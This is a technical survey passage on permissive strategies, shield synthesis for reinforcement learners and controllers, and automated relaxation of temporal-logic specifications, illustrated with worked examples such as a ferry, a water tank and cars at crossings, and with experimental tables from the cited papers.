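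Deciding whether a multi-strategy can keep its average penalty below a given threshold is in both NP and coNP, and so is the discounted version. Goeminne and Monmege (2024) use penalties for games with several players in *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*. Each player has a multi-strategy, and every combination of strategies that the multi-strategies allow must be an equilibrium.

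### Multi-strategies for probabilistic systems

Robots slip and wireless messages get lost, so a designer may only be able to guarantee a probability or an average. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, add chance to the game between controller and environment. The requirement sets a bound on the probability of reaching a goal or on an expected total, such as the number of moves. They define a multi-strategy as a function

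θ : S_c → Dist(2^A), with θ(s)(∅) = 0,

where S_c contains the states in which the controller moves, 2^A contains all sets of actions, and Dist stands for probability distributions. A deterministic multi-strategy always allows the same set of actions in a given state. A randomised one draws the set at random on each visit. In both cases the controller may take any action in the set. A multi-strategy is sound if the requirement holds whichever allowed actions the controller takes and whatever the environment does.

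If ψ(s, a) is the penalty for forbidding action *a* in state *s*, the local penalty in *s* is

pen(s) = Σ_B θ(s)(B) · Σ_{a∉B} ψ(s, a),

where *B* ranges over the sets of actions available in *s*. The static penalty adds this up over all states. The dynamic penalty is the expected sum along a run in the worst case, so a prohibition counts for little in a state that the system rarely visits.

In one example, a robot has to reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average, while another robot may get in its way. Forbidding one action in one location is enough, which gives a static penalty of 1 if every action has weight 1. A randomised multi-strategy reduces the penalty to 0.7. With a limit of 16 moves, the multi-strategy can allow every action.

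The ferry's problem also arises with randomised multi-strategies. Suppose the multi-strategy forbids waiting with probability ε at each step and otherwise allows both actions. The ferry then leaves with probability 1, and the static penalty is ε. With ε = 0.01, it may wait 99 times on average. Every ε above 0 is sound, but ε = 0 allows the ferry to wait forever, so no sound ε is the smallest. Dräger and colleagues use a game of this form to prove that an optimal randomised multi-strategy need not exist for static penalties. They leave the question open for dynamic penalties. They consider only memoryless multi-strategies, of which finitely many are deterministic, so a deterministic optimum exists whenever the requirement is achievable.

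Finding a good multi-strategy is harder than in the games with summed penalties and no chance. Dräger and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any sound multi-strategy stays within a given penalty, for both deterministic and randomised multi-strategies and both kinds of penalty. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem. Forbidding an action corresponds to packing an item, with the penalty as its weight and the gain in expected reward as its value. The deterministic problem is in NP and the randomised one is in PSPACE. Improving the PSPACE bound would be difficult, since it would settle a long-open question about comparing sums of square roots.

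To compute deterministic multi-strategies in practice, they use mixed integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The variable y(s, a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action *a* in state *s* and 0 if it forbids it. The variable x(s) stands for the expected reward that the multi-strategy guarantees from *s*, scaled to stay below 1. For static penalties, the program minimises

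Σ (1 − y(s, a)) · ψ(s, a),

apart from a small term that breaks ties, under three main constraints:

- The guaranteed reward in the initial state is at least the required bound.
- The multi-strategy allows at least one action in every controller state.
- For every action *a* in a controller state *s*, x(s) ≤ r(s, a) + Σ_t δ(s, a)(t) · x(t) + (1 − y(s, a)).

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and δ(s, a)(t) is the probability of moving to state *t*. If the multi-strategy allows *a*, the last term is 0, and x(s) cannot exceed what *a* guarantees. If it forbids *a*, the last term is 1 and the constraint has no effect. States in which the environment moves have the same constraint without the last term. Extra variables rule out false solutions in which a loop without rewards appears to yield a reward.

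The solver produces successively better multi-strategies, all of them sound, so a user short of time can stop early. For the randomised case, the method approximates the probabilities by multiples of 1/*M*. It needs to consider at most two sets of actions per state, because more would not reduce the penalty.

The table compares the times needed to find an ordinary strategy and an optimal deterministic multi-strategy, using Gurobi, the faster of the two solvers overall.

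| Case study | States | One strategy | Multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing services in a cloud | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s |
| Data sources for a stock-market app | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.62 s |
| Energy use in a local grid | 62,245 | 5.64 s | 19.40 s |
| Investor in a futures market | 21,593 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s |
| Forming teams of agents | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s |
| Agreement in a sensor network | 1,240 | 0.05 s | 1.65 s |

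Permissiveness made synthesis 3 to 95 times slower in these cases. For the investor, requiring an immediate share purchase and allowing every action afterward was enough to secure 90% of the highest expected profit. In the local grid, the goal was to limit how often a selfish user ignored the rules for spreading demand. Lowering the permitted probability from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the penalty from 52 to 186.

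Randomised multi-strategies never did worse than deterministic ones in the tests, even though the solver often reached its five-minute limit. They lowered the penalty from 2 to 0.38 in the sensor network but made no difference for the investor.

### Learning within a permissive strategy

Wen and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error, to choose among the permitted actions. The designer knows the specification but not the rewards, which might reflect a human operator's preferences. Their method first computes a permissive strategy and removes from the game every move that the strategy forbids. The learner then explores the remaining game, in which every run satisfies the specification. Shields restrict a learner in a similar way.

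The main theorem covers safety specifications of the form φ₀ ∧ G φ₁, where φ₀ and φ₁ concern only the current step and the next. For these specifications, an algorithm can compute the maximally permissive strategy in time linear in the number of moves and the length of the formula. This strategy includes every winning strategy, so once learning has converged, the controller earns the highest reward that any winning strategy can guarantee against a hostile environment. Outside this class, the resulting controller is still correct, but the permissive strategy may exclude the best behaviour.

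There may also be no best behaviour. Suppose the ferry earns 10 for every step it begins at the pier, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. It earns 10 in total if it leaves at once and about 69 if it waits ten times first. The total approaches 100 as the number of waits grows, but only a ferry that never leaves would earn 100. Wen and colleagues use a similar game to show that an optimal winning strategy with finite memory need not exist.

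In the first experiment, two robots took turns moving on a square grid, and the controlled one had to avoid collisions. It earned a reward whenever it stood diagonally next to the other robot, which it could discover only by trying. On a 4-by-4 grid, computing the maximally permissive strategy took 0.21 seconds and learning took 16 seconds. The learned strategy reached the theoretical maximum from every state. On a 10-by-10 grid, computing the permissive strategy took 300 seconds and learning took 772 seconds.

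The second experiment added a liveness requirement that the controlled robot keep visiting two opposite corners, provided that the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. The learned reward fell because the permissive strategy no longer included all the winning strategies. The requirement itself should hardly have reduced the achievable reward, since the robot could follow its earlier strategy for arbitrarily long periods between visits.

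In a third experiment, Wen and colleagues measured how much counters help. The robot had to return repeatedly to either of two corners of a 3-by-3 grid. They compared a memoryless permissive strategy with strategies that use a counter to limit the number of moves between visits. Any such limit turns the requirement into a safety property, for which a maximally permissive strategy exists. The maximum reward any strategy could earn was 10.

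| Limit on the counter | Highest learned reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| none (memoryless strategy) | 5.74 | 10 s |
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 42 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |

Even the tightest limit raised the reward by about 40% without lengthening the learning time. Doubling the limit from 10 to 20 added only 0.4 to the reward, and learning took more than six times as long.

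## Shields for learning systems (from 2015)

A shield requires less modelling than letting a learner explore inside a permissive strategy, as in the last section, where the designer has to model the whole game. It is a small synthesised component that monitors another decision-maker, such as a neural network or, more recently, a language-model agent, and changes its actions only where a few critical rules require it. The designer doesn't have to prove the decision-maker correct.

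### A guard for an untrusted circuit

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced shields in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) to protect hardware circuits that engineers could not verify, either because the proof was too large or because a supplier had delivered a component without its source code. Synthesising the whole circuit would require a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the circuit itself. Their shield reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output immediately. Unlike the security monitors of Schneider and Ligatti, it cannot halt the system, hold an output back or insert a time step, because a circuit must produce an output at every tick.

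Bloem and colleagues require a shield to satisfy correctness, meaning that the circuit and shield together always satisfy the critical properties, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only if necessary and as little as possible. Their example is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. A shield that always kept both roads red would be correct, but it would override everything the circuit was designed to do to keep traffic moving.

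Two measures make the second demand precise. The first is the distance between the shield's outputs and the circuit's, which grows with every difference and never shrinks. The second is the severity of the circuit's own violations, which is 0 for a run that satisfies the properties. The distance may never exceed the severity, so a shield cannot deviate before a violation by the circuit is unavoidable. If it deviated while the run still had a correct continuation, the circuit could follow that continuation, and the severity would be 0 while the distance was greater than 0.

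In practice, "unavoidable" has to refer to the worst case. The shield of Bloem and colleagues steps in as soon as the circuit leaves the winning region. *Towards Responsible AI* gives an example of a run that leaves the winning region but, by luck, never reaches an unsafe state. A 2017 definition of minimum interference would have required the shield to allow this run, although no shield could have predicted that it would stay safe.

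After a correction, the shield must resume monitoring without information about which correct output the circuit should have produced. Suppose the traffic light switches straight from green on the farm road to green on the highway. The shield can keep the farm road green for another step or set both roads to red. If the circuit then keeps the highway green, a shield that set both roads to red can let that output through, but one that kept the farm road green must intervene again. Bloem and colleagues therefore look for a *k*-stabilising shield, which deviates for at most *k* consecutive steps after a violation. It tracks every state that the circuit's correct output could have led to, and rules states out as further outputs arrive. If the circuit violates a property again during the recovery, the shield still enforces the properties but stops minimising its deviations.

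For some specifications no *k* is large enough. Suppose a device must output A at every step or B at every step, and its first output is C. The shield has to replace C with A or B. If it chooses A and the device outputs B from then on, the shield must override the device forever because of a single mistake.

Changing even one output can have a long effect. In a test with a faulty bus arbiter, the shield blocked a burst of data transfers that began too early. The arbiter continued as if the burst had started, so it began no other burst until that one would have ended. A count of corrected outputs would not measure this lost time. Synthesizing the shields took between 0.1 and 242 seconds for six sets of arbiter properties, and did not finish within an hour for three others.

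### Before or after the learner

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning, placing them either before or after the learner chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-shield also works with a finished policy that cannot take a list as input, and the learner needs no information about the shield.

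When a post-shield replaces an action, the designer can either penalize the learner for the action it proposed or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. Under the second option, the learner has no reason to avoid proposing unsafe actions, which does no harm as long as the shield stays in place. A penalized learner also needs the shield after training, because its final policy is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

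Alshiekh and colleagues give the learner more influence by letting it rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes another only if every ranked action is unsafe. The learner can also update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

Both kinds of shield come from the same construction:

1. Write the safety specification as an automaton.
2. Write a second automaton, the abstraction, that describes roughly how the environment can respond to actions. It may leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it must allow every behaviour that can really occur.
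3. Combine the two into a safety game. A state is safe if the specification still holds, or if the environment has already done something that the abstraction rules out.
4. Compute the winning region W by deletion.
5. In game state *g* with observation *l*, allow the actions { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }, where δ gives the next state. A post-shield replaces any other action with a fixed member of this set.

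Under the second condition in step 3, the shield guarantees nothing once its model has proved wrong. This allows the model to be small. For example, the learner may take thousands of pixels as input while the shield uses only a few facts about the distance to a wall.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank, whose valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. An open valve adds 1 or 2 litres per second, and users draw up to 1 litre per second. The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above level 93, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could raise the level from 94 to the forbidden 100. The learner must save energy within these limits, without knowing in advance how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

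A learning algorithm that converges without a shield also converges with one, provided the learner can observe the shield's state and the way the shield chooses replacement actions doesn't change over time. This is because the shield and environment together then form another environment of the usual kind.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task.

| Task | Rules | Time to build the shield | Result |
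|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9-by-9 grid | no crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15-by-9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no violations, best path found with one setting |
| Simulated car | no crashes into walls | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
| Submarine game *Seaquest* | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | – | no violations, score unchanged |
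| Hot-water tank | no overflow or running dry, valve settings last three seconds | under 1 s | same optimal policy, reached sooner |

On the grids, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On the larger grid, only a learner that ranked three actions and was not punished for corrected actions found the best path. Learners that proposed a single action, or that were punished, learned a worse path. On the smaller grid, a learner with large penalties but no shield never reached the maximum reward.

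The car moved 3 pixels per step around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel field and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees at a time. Its shield's only input was on which sides a wall was less than 60 pixels away. Without the shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the learner's only input was the screen, while the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator.

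In all these tests, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones. However, the conditions were favourable because the abstraction was exact on both grids, so a crude model could not cause the shield to block an action. The comparison covers rewards and violations, but not how often the shields intervened.

### What "minimal" leaves open

*Towards Responsible AI* defines interference so that any two shields can be compared. A situation is a history together with the current observation. The interference set of a post-shield for a given agent contains every situation in which the agent might choose an action that the shield would replace. For a pre-shield, it contains every situation in which the agent, without the shield, might choose an action missing from the shield's list. A shield that changes nothing has an empty interference set for every agent, but it is generally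 not correct. A shield can be made correct by having it ignore the agent and follow a correct controller, but it then interferes in almost every situation.

A correct shield is minimal if, for every agent, its interference set is contained in that of every other correct shield. Such a shield never interferes with an agent that is already correct. A minimal pre-shield is unique, and minimal post-shields can differ only in the actions they substitute. In a safety game, the maximally permissive winning strategy yields both a minimal pre-shield and a minimal post-shield.

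With liveness, a minimal shield may not exist, for the same reason that the ferry had no most permissive strategy. Every correct shield must at some point overrule "wait", and the pilot may have been about to leave at the next step. The shield then interferes with a correct plan, so it is not minimal. (Shields built from strategy templates, which a later section covers, enforce liveness in another way.)

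The definition also treats all interventions alike, whether the shield replaces firm braking with slightly firmer braking or with a swerve. For classifiers that must treat groups fairly, *Towards Responsible AI* instead assigns a penalty to each intervention and minimises the total.

Even where a minimal shield exists, it may block harmless actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that their shields interfere as little as possible among those that work in every environment the abstraction allows. If the shield blocks an action, taking it would leave a nonzero probability of a later violation in at least one of those environments, whatever the learner did next, but the learner may be acting in a different one. For example, if the pipe to the hot-water tank never delivers more than 1 litre per second, opening the valve at levels 94, 95 and 96 is safe, because three seconds add at most 3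 litres. The shield still forbids it because its model allows for 2 litres per second.

Late information has a similar effect. Suppose the shield for the small tank in the first section, where levels 1 to 5 are safe, receives each reading one step late. The last reading was 2 and the valve has been open since, so the level is now 3 or 4. Either setting is safe at level 3, but leaving the valve open at level 4 could raise the level to 6. Since the level may be 4, the shield must not let the valve stay open. *Towards Responsible AI* proves that a minimal shield exists under such delays if some strategy can win with delayed readings. This shield is minimal only among shields with the same delay, so a faster sensor could give the learner more freedom under the same rules.

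The specification may also forbid more than the designer intends. One *Seaquest* rule stops the submarine from surfacing without divers while it has enough oxygen. The shield blocks this move even when it may be a good way to dodge an enemy.

### Accepting some risk

A safety game accounts for everything the environment might do, however unlikely. A pedestrian on the pavement could step into the road at any moment, so a shield based on such a game might never let a car drive past at normal speed. Probabilistic shields, which Nils Jansen and others introduced in 2020, instead restrict actions based on the probability of harm. *Towards Responsible AI* applies them to automated parking in a simulator, using a probabilistic model of a pedestrian.

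Let T be the set of unsafe states and *k* the number of steps the shield looks ahead, which may be infinite. In state *s*, the shield allows action *a* if

P_max(avoid T for k steps after a in s) ≥ λ · P_max(avoid T for k steps from s).

P_max is the highest probability any policy can achieve, and the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. The shield allows every action when λ = 0 and only the safest actions when λ = 1.

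Suppose a car can brake, coast or accelerate, and its best chances of avoiding a collision after each action are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60, respectively. With λ = 0.9, an action needs a chance of at least 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, so the car may brake or coast. With λ = 0.97, the minimum is about 0.951, so the car may only brake. With λ = 0.5, the car may take any of the three actions.

Because the shield compares each action with the best one available, it always allows the learner at least one action. This is useful when no action is certain to be safe, since an ordinary shield would then have none to allow. But the threshold does not guarantee a fixed level of safety. If the best action in some state has only a 0.5 chance of avoiding a collision, a shield with λ = 0.9 also allows actions with a chance as low as 0.45.

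Small risks can also add up, because the threshold limits the risk of each action separately. Suppose a car can always either wait, which is perfectly safe, or overtake, which causes a crash with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns the car to the same situation. With λ = 0.99 and no limit on *k*, the shield allows overtaking every time, because a car that overtakes once and then waits forever avoids a crash with probability 0.99. A learner that overtakes a hundred times has a 37% chance of avoiding a crash. With λ = 0.995, the shield would never allow overtaking. A designer who wants to limit the risk of a whole journey therefore has to consider its length when setting λ.

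### Rules about numbers

The shields described so far work with facts that are either true or false. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024), Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues build shields for LTL formulas that contain numerical comparisons. In their running example, the environment supplies an integer *x* at each step and the system responds with an integer *y*. If *x* is below 10, the next *y* must be above 9. If *x* is 10 or more, the current *y* may not exceed *x*. Suppose *x* is 5 and then 10. The second *y* must be above 9 and at most 10, so if the system proposes 11, the shield has to replace it with 10.

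Their method turns each comparison into a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that records which combinations of these variables are possible for each input. An ordinary synthesis tool can then solve the game, and a solver translates the result back into numbers. Rodríguez and colleagues identify two shortcuts in this process that make the shield stricter.

A shield can be built from a single synthesised controller instead of the winning region. At each step the controller chooses which comparisons should be true and which false, and the shield rejects any answer that produces a different combination, even a harmless one. The learner can still choose among numerical values that fit the controller's combination, but it would have no influence if all outputs were true-or-false. A shield built from the winning region accepts everything this shield accepts and often more, but it takes longer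 to compute.

The second shortcut is to leave some kinds of input out of the translation. If *x* is 0, the integers from 1 to 9 are all greater than *x* and at most 9, but if *x* is 9, no integer meets both conditions. An opponent gains nothing by playing 0 instead of 9, so a tool that only has to decide whether a controller exists can treat every *x* below 10 as 9. A shield based on this simplification remains correct, but for *x* = 0 it rejects the answer 2 even where the rules allow it.

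When the shield must replace a number, it can choose the safe value closest to the one proposed, to change the learner's plan as little as possible. The simplified translation can also push the replacement further from the proposal. In an example where *x* is 0 and the learner proposes an unsafe 11, the fuller translation yields 9 and the simplified one yields 0.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested a shield on neural networks that steered a robot through a grid with obstacles and noisy positions. They trained 500 networks and kept the best, but none of the 500 avoided collisions entirely. They report results for ten networks, with 100 episodes each.

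| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reached the target | 86–92% | 89–93% |
| Episodes with a collision | 1–6% | 0% |
| Additional running time | – | 182–251% |

No network became less successful with the shield. Across all ten networks, collisions fell from 24 in 1,000 episodes to none, but the number of successes rose by only 10 because some robots that would have crashed went round in loops instead. The shield's rule covered only collisions at the next step, so it could block a bad move without helping the robot find a good one. The main drawback was the extra computing time, because the shield had to check every action even though it replaced only a few.

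### Speed, acceleration and jerk

A rule about positions alone is too coarse for a moving vehicle. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but in serious danger if it is moving fast. If the model lets the car choose any new speed at each step, a shield that checks only positions can let it drive fast towards the wall and then stop just in front of it, hard enough to injure the passengers. If the designer instead puts a wide forbidden zone around the wall, the shield also keeps out a car that is slowly entering a parking space.

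Cano and colleagues therefore define safety with discrete derivatives, which a program can calculate from successive positions. With positions s₁, s₂, … and one unit of time per step, the first three are:

- speed: sₜ − sₜ₋₁
- acceleration: sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂
- jerk, the change in acceleration: sₜ − 3sₜ₋₁ + 3sₜ₋₂ − sₜ₋₃

A car at positions 0, 5, 10 and 10 at successive steps has speeds of 5, 5 and 0. If the wall is at 11, every position is safe, but the last acceleration and the jerk are both −5. A rule that limits acceleration to between −2 and 2 would forbid this stop, so the shield would have to slow the car down earlier.

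A derivative of order *k* depends on *k* + 1 consecutive positions, so the obvious construction is an ordinary safety game whose states are sequences of *k* + 1 positions. Cano and colleagues show that the shield needs to store only the last *k*. Before allowing an action, the shield can add each possible next position to the stored ones and check the rule on the completed sequence.

Storing fewer than *k* positions may not be enough. In the game that proves this, the environment reveals one of two signals, and the controller passes through a corridor of *k* − 1 identical cells and then has to repeat the signal. A shield that stores *k* positions still has the signal in memory at that point, but one that stores *k* − 1 has only the corridor, so it can't determine which answer is right.

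The number of possible sequences grows quickly with *k*, so the algorithm can take time proportional to |S|^(k+1) · |A|, where |S| is the number of positions and |A| the number of actions. To save time, Cano and colleagues solve the rules one at a time, first for position, then speed, then acceleration and so on. A sequence can be winning at one level only if the same sequence without its oldest position was winning at the previous level. The algorithm therefore discards most sequences that end in a losing position or speed before it examines their acceleration. The resulting shield is exactly as permissive as the one computed in a single pass.

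The experiments compared the methods on a car that moves on a two-dimensional grid, subject to disturbances. Each run used a laptop and was stopped after 60 seconds. The last column gives the share of sequences that the level-by-level method discarded at the start of its final level.

| Grid | Derivatives limited | Storing k + 1 positions | Storing k positions | Level by level | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
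| 40 × 40 | 3 | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s | 0% |
| 20 × 20 | 5 | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s | 90.0% |
| 20 × 20, other limits | 5 | 46.5 s | 5.4 s | 6.5 s | 58.7% |
| 470 × 120 | 4 | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s | 89.7% |
| 540 × 120 | 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s | 89.7% |

On the second of these grids, solving level by level also cut the memory needed from 789 to 131 megabytes. It helps most when the lower levels rule out a lot, but when they rule out little, the extra passes can add more work than they save. In one large case with wider limits on speed and acceleration, all three methods ran out of time.

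Cano and colleagues also simulated a car that favors keeping its speed when choosing among the actions its shield allows. As it approached a wall or an obstacle, it usually steered away instead of braking. With limits on more derivatives, it tended to avoid high speeds and sharp turns, and it took longer to finish. Every action that is safe at one level is also safe at the level below, so adding limits can only reduce the car's options. Whether the lost time is worthwhile depends on how much acceleration and jerk the passengers or cargo can tolerate, and the designer has to include those limits in the specification.

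## Relaxing the requirements (from 2016)

A designer who cannot give a controller more ways to act can still relax its requirements. In the small water tank, no controller can meet an upper limit of 2. A limit of 3 can be met, but only by a controller that never has a choice of action, while a limit of 5 leaves the controller some choice.

Enlarging the safe set cannot shrink the winning region. Let S be the old safe set and S′ a new one that contains it. If the controller can win from a state s when the safe set is S, it has a strategy that keeps every run from s in S. Those runs also stay in S′, so the same strategy wins when the safe set is S′, and s belongs to the new winning region. The same argument works for specifications other than safety. If every run that satisfies φ also satisfies φ′, any strategy that guarantees φ also guarantees φ′.

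Weakening an assumption, by contrast, can make a realizable specification unrealizable, because the controller must then meet its guarantees in more situations.

The harm from relaxing the tank's limit depends on how the controller uses its added freedom. With a limit of 3, the water rises above level 2 only when a refill from level 1 adds 2. With a limit of 5, a controller may keep the tank between levels 3 and 5 forever. If the old limit had a purpose, such as keeping the water below an overflow pipe, the new specification no longer reflects it. A designer therefore needs a way to relax a requirement no more than necessary, or to keep the original as a preference.

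### Requirements with adjustable numbers

To relax a requirement slightly, an algorithm needs numbers it can adjust, but LTL treats "level ≤ 2" only as a statement that is true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, describes real-valued signals and puts time limits on the operators. For example, G[0,60] (level < 5) requires the level to stay below 5 for the next 60 seconds, and F[0,60] (level > 4) requires it to exceed 4 at some point in that time.

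STL also measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. For G this is the smallest margin over the interval, and for F the largest. If the level reads 2.0, 3.5 and 4.6, the run satisfies "always below 5" with a margin of 0.4. It violates "always below 4" by 0.6, and would satisfy the formula if the limit were raised to just above 4.6.

Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use these numbers to repair specifications automatically. Their controllers plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first step, and then plan again from the new state. A program translates the requirements and the physics of the system into linear constraints, some of them on whole-number variables, and a solver looks for a plan that satisfies them all. If there is no such plan, the repair proceeds as follows:

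1. The solver isolates a set of constraints that conflict with one another, but no longer conflict once any one of them is gone.
2. The program traces these constraints back to comparisons in the formula, such as "acceleration ≥ 1.5".
3. It gives each constraint f ≤ 0 that comes from such a comparison a slack variable s ≥ 0, which turns it into f − s ≤ 0. The constraints that describe the physics stay as they are.
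4. The solver looks for the plan with the least total slack. If there is still no plan, the program finds the next conflict and adds slack there too.
5. The program turns the slack into a new formula. To move a threshold, it uses the largest slack that the comparison needed at any step. To change the time limits instead, it keeps the longest interval in which the comparison needed no slack.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the new formula is feasible, that no smaller change of the same type would work, and that the method finds a repair whenever some change of thresholds or times would suffice. "Feasible" means only that a plan exists for the number of steps the controller looks ahead, which is ten in their first examples.

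### Which change is the smallest?

In the main example, two cars start from rest, each one metre from a crossing. The other car accelerates at 2 m/s². The controlled car must accelerate at 1.5 to 2.5 m/s², and the two cars must never both be within half a metre of the crossing. No plan satisfies both rules. If the designer keeps the distance rule, the method lowers the minimum acceleration from 1.5 to 0.68 m/s².

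A short calculation gives almost the same number. The other car has to travel 1.5 metres to clear the zone, which takes √1.5 ≈ 1.22 seconds. In that time the controlled car may travel at most half a metre, so its acceleration *a* must satisfy ½ · *a* · 1.5 ≤ 0.5, or *a* ≤ 0.67. (The method works in time steps of 0.2 seconds.)

But without the designer's instruction, the method shrinks the zone around the crossing, moving one edge by 0.26 metres and another by 0.07, and leaves the acceleration rule unchanged. The total slack is 0.33, compared with 0.82 for the slower car, so this counts as the smaller change. Ghosh and colleagues comment that the cars still do not collide and that the original requirement was too strict. They may be right, but the comparison sets metres against metres per second squared. If the designer had written the distances in centimetres, the same change would have counted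 as 33, and the method would have slowed the car down instead. The smallest repair is therefore well defined only after someone has decided how to weigh clearance against acceleration.

The method lets designers make this decision by giving each comparison a weight or by ruling out changes to it. In one test, a car waits in the middle of a junction to turn left, and the traffic light turns red before the oncoming cars have passed. Ghosh and colleagues did not allow changes to the traffic-light rules, so the method raised the car's speed limit from 1 to 2.42 and its acceleration limit from 1 to 11.9. The car could then turn before the other cars arrived, but this solution is useful only if the car can accelerate that hard.

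The choice between changing a threshold, a time or an assumption can matter just as much. In another example, a car must keep its speed at 0.5 or more if a second car's initial speed is at least 0.5. The second car starts at 0.55 and the controlled car starts from rest, so it breaks the rule immediately. Ghosh and colleagues obtain three repairs:

- Lower the required speed from 0.5 to −0.01. The new threshold has to cover the worst moment, which is the start, so a car that never moves would satisfy it.
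- Apply the rule only from 0.6 seconds onwards. The car has enough time to reach the required speed and must then keep it.
- Raise the speed in the assumption from 0.5 to 0.56. The second car is slower than that, so the assumption is false and the controller owes nothing.

All three repairs make the problem feasible, but only the change of time preserves the purpose of the rule. The last repair is another case of satisfying a specification by making its assumption false.

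A deadline also caused the problem in a model of an aircraft's power supply. When a generator fails, the controller must restore power to an essential part of the network within 100 milliseconds. It has to open a switch to disconnect the failed generator and confirm that the switch has opened before closing another. Each switch may take up to 80 milliseconds, so the two together can take 160. The method produced two possible fixes, either extending the deadline to 160 milliseconds or assuming that each switch responds within 40. The choice depends on whether the equipment can survive another 60 milliseconds without power and whether the airline can buy faster switches.

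### Hard and soft requirements

A designer can also leave a requirement as it is and mark it as less important than others. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide a specification into hard requirements, which the controller must guarantee, and soft ones, which it should satisfy as far as possible. The hard part can be any LTL formula. Each soft requirement has the form G φ, where φ is itself a safety property, and the controller earns points for the strongest version of "always" that it can guarantee. With *n* soft requirements, the points are:

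| What the controller guarantees | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| φ holds at every step | G φ | n² + n + 1 |
| φ holds from some step on | FG φ | n² + n |
| φ holds again and again | GF φ | n² |
| none of these | – | 0 |

In the tank, levels 1 to 5 could be the hard requirement and "never above level 2" the soft one. Suppose users draw enough water to lower the level by 1 at every step with the valve closed. A controller that opens the valve only at level 1 may overshoot to level 3 after any refill, but the level then drops back to 2, so "level ≤ 2" holds again and again. No controller can do better, because at level 1 it has to open the valve. A controller that keeps the water between levels 3 and 5 also meets the hard requirement, but it is worse under the soft one because "level ≤ 2" never holds.

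With several soft requirements, this scoring ranks a controller that satisfies each of them again and again above one that always satisfies some but leaves another unsatisfied. Dimitrova and colleagues also describe the opposite order, which ranks controllers first by the number of perfectly satisfied requirements, and say the right choice depends on the application.

To find the best controller, they use bounded synthesis with a limit of *b* states. A program writes the search as a logical formula made up of clauses. All the clauses for the hard requirements must be true. The clauses for the soft requirements carry weights, and a MaxSAT solver looks for the solution with the highest total weight. If the result is not good enough, the program raises *b* and tries again. Trying every combination of weaker formulas would mean solving up to 4ⁿ separate synthesis problems for *n* soft requirements,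 or about 70 trillion for 23.

An optimal controller of bounded size always exists, but the bound is far too large to be practical. In *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019) therefore suggest stopping the search at a chosen size, after a time limit, or once the score is high enough. This longer version also extends the method to soft requirements in full LTL and to priorities among them.

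### A museum guide and a power network

In the first experiment, a robot guides visitors through a museum. It must lead each group through exhibition 1 and then exhibition 2, and return to the entrance for the next group. The key to exhibition 2 is in the staff office, and a library and a narrow passage connect the two exhibitions. The soft requirements are to stay out of the office, out of the library, and out of the passage when it is occupied. With three soft requirements, the points in the table are 13, 12, 9 and 0, and the maximum is 39.

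No controller with six or fewer states met the hard requirements. The search with eight states took 48 minutes, and the best controller scored 25. It enters the office once (12 points), never enters the library (13), and always uses the passage, occupied or not (0). With ten states, the solver found a controller that alternates between the library and the passage, scoring 12 + 9 + 9 = 30. This is the best possible score, but the solver reached its two-hour limit before proving it. Under the opposite scoring order, the eight-state controller would have ranked higher, because it fully satisfies one soft requirement and the ten-state controller fully satisfies none.

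The second experiment concerns electrical networks in which a generator may fail. The controller must always power the critical loads without exceeding any generator's capacity. The soft requirements are to keep the other loads powered and, in some of the networks, to avoid switching a load to another generator unnecessarily. In the largest network, with four generators, eight loads and 23 soft requirements, the two-state and four-state controllers both scored 12,503 out of 12,719 points. With six states, the solver timed out.

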